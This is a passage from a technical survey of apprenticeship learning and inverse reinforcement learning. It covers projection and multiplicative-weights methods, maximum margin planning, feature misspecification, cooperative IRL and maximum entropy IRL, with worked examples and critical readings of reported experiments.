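Zahavy and colleagues also sped up the method by adding "away steps", which move directly away from the worst policy in the mixture. In the small example, the starting policy at (0, 0) is useless but still has 28 percent of the weight in the mixture after two projections. Ordinary steps reduce that weight only gradually, and a third one would reduce the distance to the expert from 0.21 to 0.17. An away step removes the starting policy altogether and reduces the distance to 0.014, and the step after that matches the expert exactly. In general,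 away steps make the number of rounds grow with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², although the rate depends on the shape of the set of achievable feature expectations and could be slow for some shapes. In tests on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, the method also came closer to the expert with away steps than without them.

The learner has to estimate μ_E as well, by averaging the discounted feature totals over m recorded trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of m bounded numbers is far from its true value. Abbeel and Ng applied it to each feature separately and added up the k probabilities of a large error. They allotted half of ε to the estimate and half to the search, and found that the learner comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if

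m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a large environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same number of features. The formula still gives about 100,000 trajectories for 64 features, 95 percent confidence and an allowed shortfall of 0.1 in average reward per step. That many is enough even in the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer.

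Recordings used to estimate μ_E have to end at some point, but cutting them off after 44 steps adds an error of at most 0.1 to each feature's total when γ is 0.9. The estimate may also be a point that no policy can reach, in which case the projection formula can give a step size outside the range from 0 to 1. Zahavy and colleagues clip the step size to this range so that the mixing probabilities remain valid.

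If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose the sum misses the reward by at most ρ in every state. Each policy's return then differs from w·μ(π) by at most ρ/(1 − γ), so the gap between the learner and the expert grows by at most 2ρ/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng describe this extra loss as proportional to ρ. The factor 2/(1 − γ) is 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for the γ = 0.99 of their grid world.

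### The grid world and the driving simulator

The first test used Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid, which was divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. Each region had a random positive reward with probability 0.1 and no reward otherwise. The agent could try to move up, down, left or right, but 30 percent of its attempts produced a random move. When the learner knew μ_E exactly, the two methods approached it at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly faster.

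Abbeel and Ng varied the number of demonstrations and compared their method with three simple forms of copying. One repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule for each region, either the expert's most frequent action there or the observed mix of actions. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the alternatives needed. The two region-based methods never reached the expert's performance, because one rule per region can't express the expert's policy. Telling the learner which regions carried reward further reduced the number of trajectories it needed.

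The set-up favoured apprenticeship learning in two ways. The learner had the exact transition probabilities, which none of the copying methods used. Its score was also the value, under the true reward, of the best policy on its list, which a learner could not identify in practice. Even so, it needed far fewer demonstrations than the copying methods, which makes sense because it estimates only 64 totals, while the cell-by-cell copy has to see what the expert does in thousands of cells.

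In the driving simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or onto the verge on either side, and sometimes it can avoid a collision only by leaving the road. Of the fifteen features, five indicate the car's lane or verge and ten indicate its distance to the nearest car. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each of the five two-minute demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng then picked a policy by inspection.

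The table gives percentages of time, first for the demonstrator and then for the learned policy.

| Style | Collisions | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | 0 / 0.01 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Right lane, swerving off the road to avoid cars | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
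| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The learned policies closely reproduce the collision rates in all five styles. The largest mismatch is in the nasty style, where the demonstrator spent 46.7 percent of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32.0 percent. Without a true reward to score the driving, we can't tell whether this difference makes the learned policy worse. It does if the demonstrator preferred the middle lane, but not if the demonstrator only wanted to hit cars, whichever lane they were in.

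The results are weaker evidence for the theorems than they may appear. One two-minute drive provides far fewer trajectories than the guarantee requires, and the guarantee covers the mixture, or the list as a whole, rather than a policy picked by eye. The person who picked the policy knew what the style should look like, and so supplied some of the knowledge the algorithm was meant to extract. Oddly, the demonstrator's published shares for the right lane and the right verge in the third style also appear in the fourth, swapped but identical to four decimal places. This could be chance or a mistake in preparing the table.

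### Learning costs that work on a new map

A list of policies for one environment is of little use to a robot that must cross unfamiliar ground. The robot needs a rule that converts sensor readings at each spot into a cost, so its route planner can find the lowest-cost path on any map. Engineers usually tuned such rules by hand. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned them from routes a person had drawn on example maps.

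Their method looks for one set of weights under which the drawn route beats every other route on its map, and beats bad routes by more than it beats good ones. A loss function measures how bad an alternative is. The simplest one counts the places that the alternative visits and the drawn route does not. For each example map and every alternative route, the method requires

w·(features of drawn route) + slack ≥ w·(features of alternative) + loss of alternative

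There may be no weights that satisfy every requirement, so the slack allows violations but adds a penalty for each. The method minimises the sum of these penalties plus a separate penalty on the length of w.

There are too many alternative routes to check one by one, but the planner can find the one with the highest reward plus loss. In each round, the program adds the loss to the reward of each place, which makes the places that the person avoided more attractive, and runs the planner on the altered map. It then compares the planner's feature totals with those of the drawn route, moves the weights in favour of features that the drawn route has more of, and shrinks all the weights a little. If the drawn route has the highest total even with the loss added, its reward on the original map exceeds that of the alternatives by a margin.

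Like the projection method, this procedure adjusts weights by comparing feature totals, but its goal is different. Abbeel and Ng try to match the expert's return under an unknown reward and guarantee nothing about the weights. Ratliff and colleagues try to reproduce the expert's route without assuming that a true reward exists, and they need the weights themselves because a planner will use them on other maps. They consider matching the expert's features the stronger requirement, because a policy that does so must perform well under every reward that is linear in those features.

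The three-policy example shows how the two aims differ. The expert's return at (0.6, 0.4) is always a weighted average of the returns at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no weights make the expert strictly better than both. Maximum margin planning therefore has to allow some slack. The best it can do for the expert is set w₁ = w₂, which makes all three policies tie, and the planner then chooses between the two pure policies by some arbitrary rule. Feature matching reproduces the expert's feature expectations exactly by mixing the two pure policies, but that mixture doesn't specify what to do on a different map.

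Ratliff and colleagues first trained the method on a satellite image with a single example route. In another part of the image, the planner followed roads if the example had followed a road, and kept to the trees if the example had done that instead. In a second test, with laser data collected by helicopter, the planned routes often matched a person's, and those that didn't still tended to follow roads rather than cross buildings and grass. A classifier that predicted the next move directly was right 70 to 85 percent of the time but produced poor routes. Costs learned from regions that a person had labelled as low, medium or high cost also gave much worse routes, even though the labels contained more explicit information. The evidence is mostly pictures of routes, apart from one chart of errors on unseen terrain.

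They also proved a guarantee for a robot that receives maps one at a time and is shown the correct route for each. If some weights fit all n maps with the required margin, the total loss grows no faster than √(n(1 + log n)), so the average loss per map approaches zero. The guarantee covers agreement with the person's routes, but not any return the person might have had in mind.

### When the features are wrong

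All of these methods depend on somebody choosing features that capture what the expert cares about. On the toy road, suppose the designer records only the lane and counts a collision as time in the right lane. The expert's feature expectations are then 9.257 for the right lane and 0.743 for the left. When the guessed weights favour the right lane, the best policy stays there and hits every slow car; when they favour the left, it moves left and never returns. A mixture that uses the first policy in 92 percent of drives and the second in 8 percent matches the expert's feature expectations, but its true value is 2.13, compared with the expert's 9.63. Because the algorithm finds zero distance between the two sets of feature expectations, its output doesn't show that anything is missing.

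The obvious precaution is to include more features. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for each state and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward. Their grid world would then need 65,536 features instead of 64 and, by their formula, about 1,900 times as many demonstrations. The learner would also lose its main advantage over copying the expert, which is that a few totals summarise behaviour in thousands of cells.

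Even a complete set of features can cause trouble if the units are wrong. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee tacitly assumes that the designer knows the correct scale of each feature. Suppose the learner's total for collisions is 0.1 above the expert's and everything else matches. The learner loses 0.1 if the weight on collisions is −1, but 1 if it is −10, as on the toy road. The larger loss doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only weights of length at most 1, but a designer who doesn't know the reward can't check that condition. Choosing a feature's units therefore amounts to guessing how much it matters. An exact match would avoid this problem, because equal totals stay equal when the features are rescaled, but an estimate from limited recordings is never exact.

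Neu and Szepesvári tested this on 10 by 10 grids with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps. They compared the max-margin method with their own, which adjusts the reward weights until the resulting policy chooses the expert's actions. They scored each method by the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits.

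| Features given to the learner | Max-margin error | Error of Neu and Szepesvári's natural-gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Scrambled by a random linear transformation | 0.070 | 0.000 |
| With random noise of up to half each feature's maximum | 0.247 | 0.016 |

The transformation discards no information, because some weighted sum of the scrambled features still equals the true reward, yet the max-margin method did worse with them, and much worse with noisy features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to max-margin, because the score measures agreement with the expert's actions, which the rival method optimises and max-margin does not. A policy can score badly on this measure and still earn the expert's return. The max-margin results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.148 for the correct features, so the increase from 0.047 to 0.070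 with scrambled features is weak evidence, though the increase with noisy features is more convincing.

Another approach is to let the program construct features. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) extended maximum margin planning to do this in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. Their program trains simple classifiers or regressions and adds the results as new features. They applied it to outdoor navigation and to legged robots. The designer no longer has to find the right combinations of measurements, but the measurements must still contain the relevant information. On the toy road, a program that receives only lane positions cannot construct a feature for collisions.

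## Apprenticeship as a game against the worst-case reward

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations also matches the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the apprentice does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly".

The three policies of the previous section have feature expectations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose the expert's are (0.3, 0.4). The expert then performs like someone who uses the first policy in 30 percent of episodes, the second in 40 percent, and wastes the remaining 30 percent on the third. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations wastes the same share of episodes. If the designer knows that more of either feature is good, the learner can drop the third policy, whatever the exact weights are.

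### An imagined opponent

Syed and Schapire described the learner's problem as a two-player zero-sum game in which the learner chooses a mixed policy ψ and an opponent chooses the reward weights w. The learner's payoff is its margin over the expert, w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E. The opponent is hypothetical and represents the learner's ignorance of the reward, on the pessimistic assumption that the reward is the worst one possible for the policy the learner picks.

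The opponent's weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, and each feature lies between −1 and 1. Nonnegative weights mean that more of a feature never lowers the reward, so the designer has to enter collisions as "no collision" or with a minus sign. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least, so the learner should make its smallest gain as large as possible. In the example, a learner that uses the policy at (1, 0) with probability p and the one at (0, 1) otherwise gains p − 0.3 on the first feature and 0.6 − p on the second. Both gains equal 0.15 at p = 0.45. Because the weights sum to 1, this mixture earns 0.15 more than the expert under every reward the opponent could choose.

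The value of the game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent moves first, the learner knows w and can use the best policy for it, which earns at least as much as the expert. In the example, the opponent's best first move is to weight the features equally. The policies at (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both earn 0.5 and the expert earns 0.35, so the margin is again 0.15.

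A designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, as Syed and Schapire recommend, but this removes the improvement over the expert. The mixture's gains become 0.15, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.15, and the opponent picks one of the negative ones. Any difference from the expert's totals is a loss on either a feature or its negative, so the learner's best choice is to match the expert exactly, and v* falls to zero. The whole gain of 0.15 came from knowing the signs, and the guarantee no longer applies if a sign is wrong. For example, if the second feature is in fact harmful and the true weights are (0, −1), the mixture earns −0.55, which is worse than the expert's −0.4.

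### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Written as a table, the game has one row for each feature and one column for each deterministic policy, which makes it far too large for all but tiny problems. Syed and Schapire therefore adapted a method by Freund and Schapire that solves such games without writing the table down. Their version, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), takes an MDP\R, an estimate of the expert's feature expectations and a number of rounds T, and works as follows:

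1. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), a number below 1 that controls how fast the weights change.
2. Define a score for each feature i, G(i) = ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4, which rescales the learner's gain on that feature to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Start with W(i) = 1 for every feature.
4. In each round, divide the W(i) by their sum to get the reward weights w.
5. Compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s).
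6. Compute that policy's feature expectations and scores.
7. Multiply each W(i) by β raised to the power G(i), and go back to step 4.
8. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that gives each of the T policies a probability of 1/T.

Because β is below 1, a feature loses more weight the further the learner is ahead of the expert on it. The reward therefore shifts towards the features where the learner is behind. Here are the first rounds of the small example, with T = 20 and one-step episodes (γ = 0).

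| Round | Weights w | Best policy | Gain over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | (1, 0), after a tie | +0.7, −0.4 |
| 2 | (0.484, 0.516) | (0, 1) | −0.3, +0.6 |
| 3 | (0.497, 0.503) | (0, 1) | −0.3, +0.6 |
| 4 | (0.510, 0.490) | (1, 0) | +0.7, −0.4 |

After 20 rounds, the algorithm has chosen the policy at (1, 0) nine times and the one at (0, 1) eleven times, so it returns exactly the 45/55 mixture. It never chooses the policy at (0, 0), because both weights stay positive.

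Zahavy and colleagues set out a short proof that this works in general, which combines two facts. First, the learner uses the best policy for the current weights in each round, as if the opponent had moved first, so its margin in that round is at least v*. Second, the weight updates have low regret, which means that the learner's average margin over the T rounds is only slightly larger than it would have been if the opponent had used the best single set of weights throughout. The difference is of order √(ln k)/((1 − γ)√T). The returned mixture averages the T policies, so its margin under any fixed weights is at least v* minus that difference.

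Syed and Schapire's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

if T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and the number of recorded trajectories is m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))². If everything else is exact, ε′ is a third of ε. Errors by the planner, errors in the estimated feature expectations, recordings that end too early and a reward that is not quite a weighted sum of the features all use up part of ε and make ε′ smaller.

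Unlike Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, this one sets no upper limit on the learner's performance. The number of rounds also grows only with ln k, while the bound for the projection method grows with k ln k. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples ln k but multiplies k ln k by 300. The growth rates differ because the two methods measure error differently. When the weights sum to 1, the learner's shortfall is never larger than its shortfall on its worst single feature. Abbeel and Ng instead bounded the straight-line distance between two vectors, which can grow with √k even if the error on each feature stays the same.

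The bound on demonstrations shrinks for the same reason. In the 64-feature case, it falls from about 100,000 trajectories under Abbeel and Ng's formula to about 14,000. Syed and Schapire did not count this as an advantage of their algorithm, because they believed the same analysis would apply to the projection method. The bounds are also very loose. In the two-feature example with ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 2,800 rounds, but 20 were enough to find the exact answer.

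Without demonstrations, the designer can set μ_E to zero and run the same algorithm to look for the policy with the highest return under the worst allowed reward. In the example, that policy is a 50/50 mixture, which returns 0.5 whatever the weights are. With the expert at (0.3, 0.4), the mixture is only slightly different, at 45/55.

Syed and Schapire also sketched a version for unknown transition probabilities. The learner estimates the transitions from the expert's recordings and trusts the estimate only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often. In its model, every other action leads to a "dead state", which keeps the learner close to what the expert did. The number of demonstrations needed now depends on the size of the environment, and Syed and Schapire's bound on it grows with the cube of the number of states.

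### Better driving than the demonstration

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in a driving simulator similar to Abbeel and Ng's, with three lanes and random traffic. Their three features had values of ½ for not touching another car, ½ for staying off the grass, and ½, ¾ or 1 for the three possible speeds. The "fast" expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The "bad" expert drove at the lowest speed and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

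| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | projection method | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | projection method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method matched both experts to the last printed digit. MWAL halved the fast expert's collisions and eliminated the bad expert's. But the table shows no difference between how MWAL drove after watching the bad expert and how it drove with no expert, so its behaviour there seems to have come from the designer's choice of signs, not from the demonstrations. The result is an improvement only if those signs are right. One of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrators hit cars on purpose, and a learner meant to imitate that driver would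 fail if it avoided collisions.

The result for the fast expert is odder because it doesn't follow from the theorem. That expert already drives at top speed and never leaves the road, so no policy can gain on those two features. The smallest gain is at most zero, so v* is zero and the theorem guarantees only that MWAL will do no worse than the expert. A policy with the expert's 1.1 collisions per second would also satisfy that guarantee.

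On the toy road, v* is also zero if the demonstrator is the bad copy that never pulls out, because no policy can spend more time in the right lane than the bad copy does. The good driver gains 0.743 on the left lane and 0.743 on avoiding collisions, but maximizing the smallest gain gives the learner no reason to prefer the good driver to the bad copy.

MWAL finds the good driver anyway because its weights shrink without reaching zero. As long as collisions keep a little weight, the best policy in every round pulls out to avoid them. Syed's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010), analyses this effect in general. Under certain technical assumptions about the game, the multiplicative-weights method finds strategies that exploit an opponent's mistakes as well as securing the value of the game. Syed uses this to explain how the learned policy can be considerably better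 than the demonstrator's.

He also argues that it makes the method particularly insensitive to the units of the features, whereas Neu and Szepesvári found that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is sensitive to them. The value of the game does depend on the units, however. If the second feature in the small example is recorded on a scale ten times smaller, the best mixture changes from 45/55 to 33/67. Its gains, in the original units, become 0.03 and 0.27 instead of 0.15 each. Both gains are positive, so the learner still beats the expert under every allowed reward, but by very little if only the first feature matters.

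### Other ways to solve the game

MWAL has to solve a complete planning problem in every round. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds with a single linear program. Its main variables are the occupancy measure of the learner's policy, x(s, a), which is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The program also has a variable B for the smallest gain. It maximises B subject to

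Σ x(s, a) φ_i(s) − μ_E(i) ≥ B for every feature i

and to constraints that make x a possible record of someone acting in the environment. For every state, the total frequency must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the frequency with which the policy arrives from elsewhere. Every x(s, a) must also be nonnegative. For Abbeel and Ng's grid world this comes to 65,537 variables, a large problem but an ordinary one. The rule that turns a mixture into a single policy also turns x into one, so the learner does not have to draw a policy for each episode.

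In experiments by Syed, Bowling and Schapire, a standard solver was up to a hundred times faster than the existing methods. Syed notes that the approach needs an explicit description of the environment because the transition probabilities appear in the constraints. MWAL can use any planner that returns good policies, including one that learns from a simulator.

The projection method solves a version of the same game. If the opponent may choose any weight vector of length at most 1, including negative weights, its best choice points from the learner's feature expectations to the expert's. The learner's margin is then minus the distance between them, so maximising the margin means matching the expert. Zahavy and colleagues used this to compare the two families of methods. Any method that relies on low-regret updates, as MWAL does, needs a number of rounds that grows with 1/ε². Reducing ε from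 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies MWAL's rounds by 100, but only doubles those of the projection method with away steps. However, the bound for away steps is proportional to k, while MWAL's is proportional to ln k. In theory, MWAL is therefore the better choice when there are many features and rough accuracy is enough. It is also the only one of the two that can use the signs of the features to beat the expert.

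All of these methods are judged by the number of planning problems they solve, regardless of how badly the learner performs in the meantime. But a car that learns on a real road has to drive tolerably from the start. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) measures the learner's total loss relative to the expert over K episodes, under the worst possible cost function. After each episode, the algorithm changes the policy slightly to lower the current cost, and changes the cost slightly to penalise the learner's departures from the expert. It never solves a complete planning problem. It also starts with no knowledge of the transitions, so it lowers the estimated cost of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration.

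For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and N expert trajectories, the average loss per episode is at most of order

√(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N)

The first term shrinks as the learner practises, but only more demonstrations can reduce the second. In this analysis, the opponent can put any cost between 0 and 1 on any state-action pair. A policy that visits some pairs less often than the expert must visit others more often, and the opponent can put the cost on those. The value of the game is zero again, so this learner aims to match how often the expert visits each pair and has no guarantee of outperforming the expert.

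Exploration can help even a learner that only has to follow an expert. Shani and colleagues tested this in a small environment, with 400 runs for each number of demonstrations, and the learner's total loss was consistently lower with exploration than without it. They argue that a small number of demonstrations does not contain enough information about the transitions, even in states that the expert visits.

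They also built a version for simulated robots and gave it ten expert trajectories per task. They compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a neural network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and uses its output as a reward. The online method did better than GAIL in their learning curves, although their introduction describes the two as comparable. GAIL's poor result on the humanoid robot may be due to a shortage of data, since its inventors had used more demonstrations and practice for that task. More surprisingly, costs that were weighted sums of features worked almost as well as costs from a neural network. A weighted sum may be enough to produce good behaviour even when it can't represent the true cost.

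Knowing the sign of every feature is one kind of prior knowledge. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, let the designer supply a guess at the entire reward, for cases where the expert may not be optimal. In terms of rewards instead of their costs, the method looks for the reward r that minimises

α‖r − r̂‖² + (the best possible return under r − the expert's return under r)

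where r̂ is the guess and α controls how much the learner trusts it. Suppose a one-step task has three actions, the expert takes them with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the designer guesses rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0. With α = 1, the solution is 0.65, 0.40 and 0.15. These rewards make the expert look less foolish than the guess does, but the first action is still the best and the apprentice always takes it. With α = 0.5, the first two actions tie and the apprentice takes the first one 85 percent of the time. As α approaches zero, the apprentice's behaviour approaches the expert's.

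Without the guess, the problem reduces to an earlier formulation by Kamoutsi and co-authors. Junca and Leiva solve both versions by making small random updates to the reward and the policy together. The guess makes the problem harder in theory, since it adds a term proportional to the cube of the number of states to their bound on the number of updates. But in tests on an inventory problem and a grid world, they found that the guess played a critical part in learning both the reward and the policy. The designer cannot tell from the demonstrations how large α should be, because a bad expert with a good guess can look the same as a good expert with a bad guess.

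### When the other player is real

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a different kind of game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Unlike the imagined opponent in MWAL, who chooses the reward to hurt the learner, the human wants the robot to learn the reward and may act differently for that reason.

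In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the two items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot infers that the preference is weak and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

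In the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each item. An expert who acted as if alone would make one of each only at θ = 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that optimal performance is not always the best way to teach, even if the robot expects optimal performance.

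They tested this on a simulated navigation task, using 500 random rewards with three features and 500 with ten. The robot used a standard IRL method in every case. One simulated human took the path with the highest reward, which usually meant going straight to the best spot and staying there. The other accepted a lower reward to bring its path's feature totals closer to those the robot would expect under the true reward, so it also visited other good areas. The robot performed significantly better after the second human's demonstrations, with both three and ten features. The advantage was greatest when the robot assumed the human was good but not perfect. If the robot assumes perfection, many different rewards explain the same path equally well, and the human can't signal which one is right. Both simulated humans were programmed with information about how the robot learned, so the experiment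 doesn't establish that people teach this way.

Researchers also infer the rewards of players who have their own aims. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who plan patrols and a poacher who then chooses where to hunt. The rangers want to infer the poacher's reward so that they can plan better patrols.

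Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rangers patrol a northern and a southern site on alternate days, in an order the poacher can't predict. One poacher values the northern site at 3 when it is free and −1 when rangers are there. Another values it at 1 either way. Both value the southern site at 1. The northern site is worth 1 on average to each poacher, so they behave identically and no amount of observation can distinguish them. If the rangers move permanently to the north, the first poacher prefers the south and the second remains indifferent. The leader's policy is part of the follower's environment, so observing the follower under one policy leaves the same ambiguity as observing any expert in a single environment. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no single leader policy provides enough information to plan well, even with unlimited data.

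Their remedy is for the leader to vary its policy on purpose. After each response, it estimates the follower's reward and picks the policy whose response should be most informative. The leader's expected loss from planning with the estimated reward falls as 1/√K after K responses, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the follower's choices are noisy in a known way. It also requires an initial period of exploration whose length grows exponentially with how sharply the follower's choices depend on its reward. In 50 runs of a simulated anti-poaching task, the active method roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods given data from the game's equilibrium, which rangers in the field would not have.

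## Probability models of the expert

Many policies can match the expert's feature expectations, and the learner still has to choose among them. Suppose a driver has three routes to work, which take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the learner knows only that the average trip takes 16 minutes. The driver could be taking the short route on 40 percent of days and the middle one on the rest, or the short route on 70 percent of days and the long one on the rest. Both policies earn the same expected return under any reward that is linear in minutes, so the learner has no reason to rule out either.

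*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that the ambiguity comes from imperfect behaviour. If the driver always took the best route, the average would be 10 minutes and only one policy would match it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms return whichever matching mixture they happen to reach.

### The least committed choice

Ziebart and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how spread out the probabilities are. Any other distribution would favour some paths in a way that the feature totals do not justify.

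| Distribution with an average of 16 minutes | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long routes only | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Short and middle routes only | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Maximum entropy | 55.4% | 29.2% | 15.4% | 0.97 |

The last row comes from a standard calculation. Write ζ for a path, f_ζ for its feature totals and f̃ for the expert's average totals. The learner maximises the entropy subject to two constraints, that the average of f_ζ equals f̃ and that the probabilities add up to 1. Give the first constraint the multipliers θ and the second the multiplier η. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

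−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + η = 0, so P(ζ) = e^(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of e^(θ·f_ζ) over all paths. The multipliers θ play the part of reward weights. Two paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e, or about 2.7, times as probable. In the example, θ is −0.64 for every ten minutes, so each route is about 1.9 times as probable as the one that takes ten minutes longer.

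To find θ, the program raises the likelihood of the recorded paths step by step. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

or the expert's features minus the model's. With θ = 0, the three routes are equally probable and the model's average is 20 minutes, 4 more than the expert's. In units of ten minutes the gradient is −0.4. A full step makes θ = −0.4 and brings the model's average down to 17.4 minutes, and the next step makes θ = −0.54 and the average 16.6. The program stops at −0.64, where the two averages agree. When actions have certain outcomes, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so the program can't get stuck at a worse solution. Because the features match at the peak, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

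A road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' program works backwards from the destination, computing for each state the total weight, Z, of all the paths that start there. The probability of an action is the share of that weight belonging to paths that begin with the action. The program then works forward from the starting point, using these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the model's feature totals.

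An older probability model treats each decision separately. It makes an action's probability proportional to e raised to the best return available after that action. Ziebart and colleagues compare it with maximum entropy on a map with three equally good routes, where the driver first chooses between route 3 and a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. The action-based model gives route 3 a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, because it splits the first choice equally between route 3 and the road to the fork. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. In larger problems, the action-based model can make the best policy less probable than a worse one. But maximum entropy's predictions depend on how the map divides up the choices. If routes 1 and 2 differ only by one short side street, it still predicts that two thirds of drivers will head for the fork, which is hard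 to believe.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxis in Pittsburgh. For 12 weeks, they recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours. The road map had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Twenty-two features described a route by its turns and its miles on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes.

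Each model received a trip's start and destination and predicted the route.

| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips matched at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
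| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The differences are statistically significant, but the improvement over the action-based model's lowest-cost route is only about one percentage point of distance. The gap in log probability is more impressive because, if the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the action-based model did. The learned costs also included 1.4 seconds for every road segment, whatever its length, which penalises routes made up of many short streets. The scores measure how well the models predict drivers, so they don't show whether the predicted routes were good.

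*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to the features. The shared distance rose to 82.6 percent, and 61.0 percent of trips matched almost completely. The fastest route scored 72.5 and 44.0 percent in that test, about the same as before, so the added information probably explains most of the gain. Models that predicted the next turn from the goal or the last few road segments, without a cost function, matched only about 62 percent of the distance.

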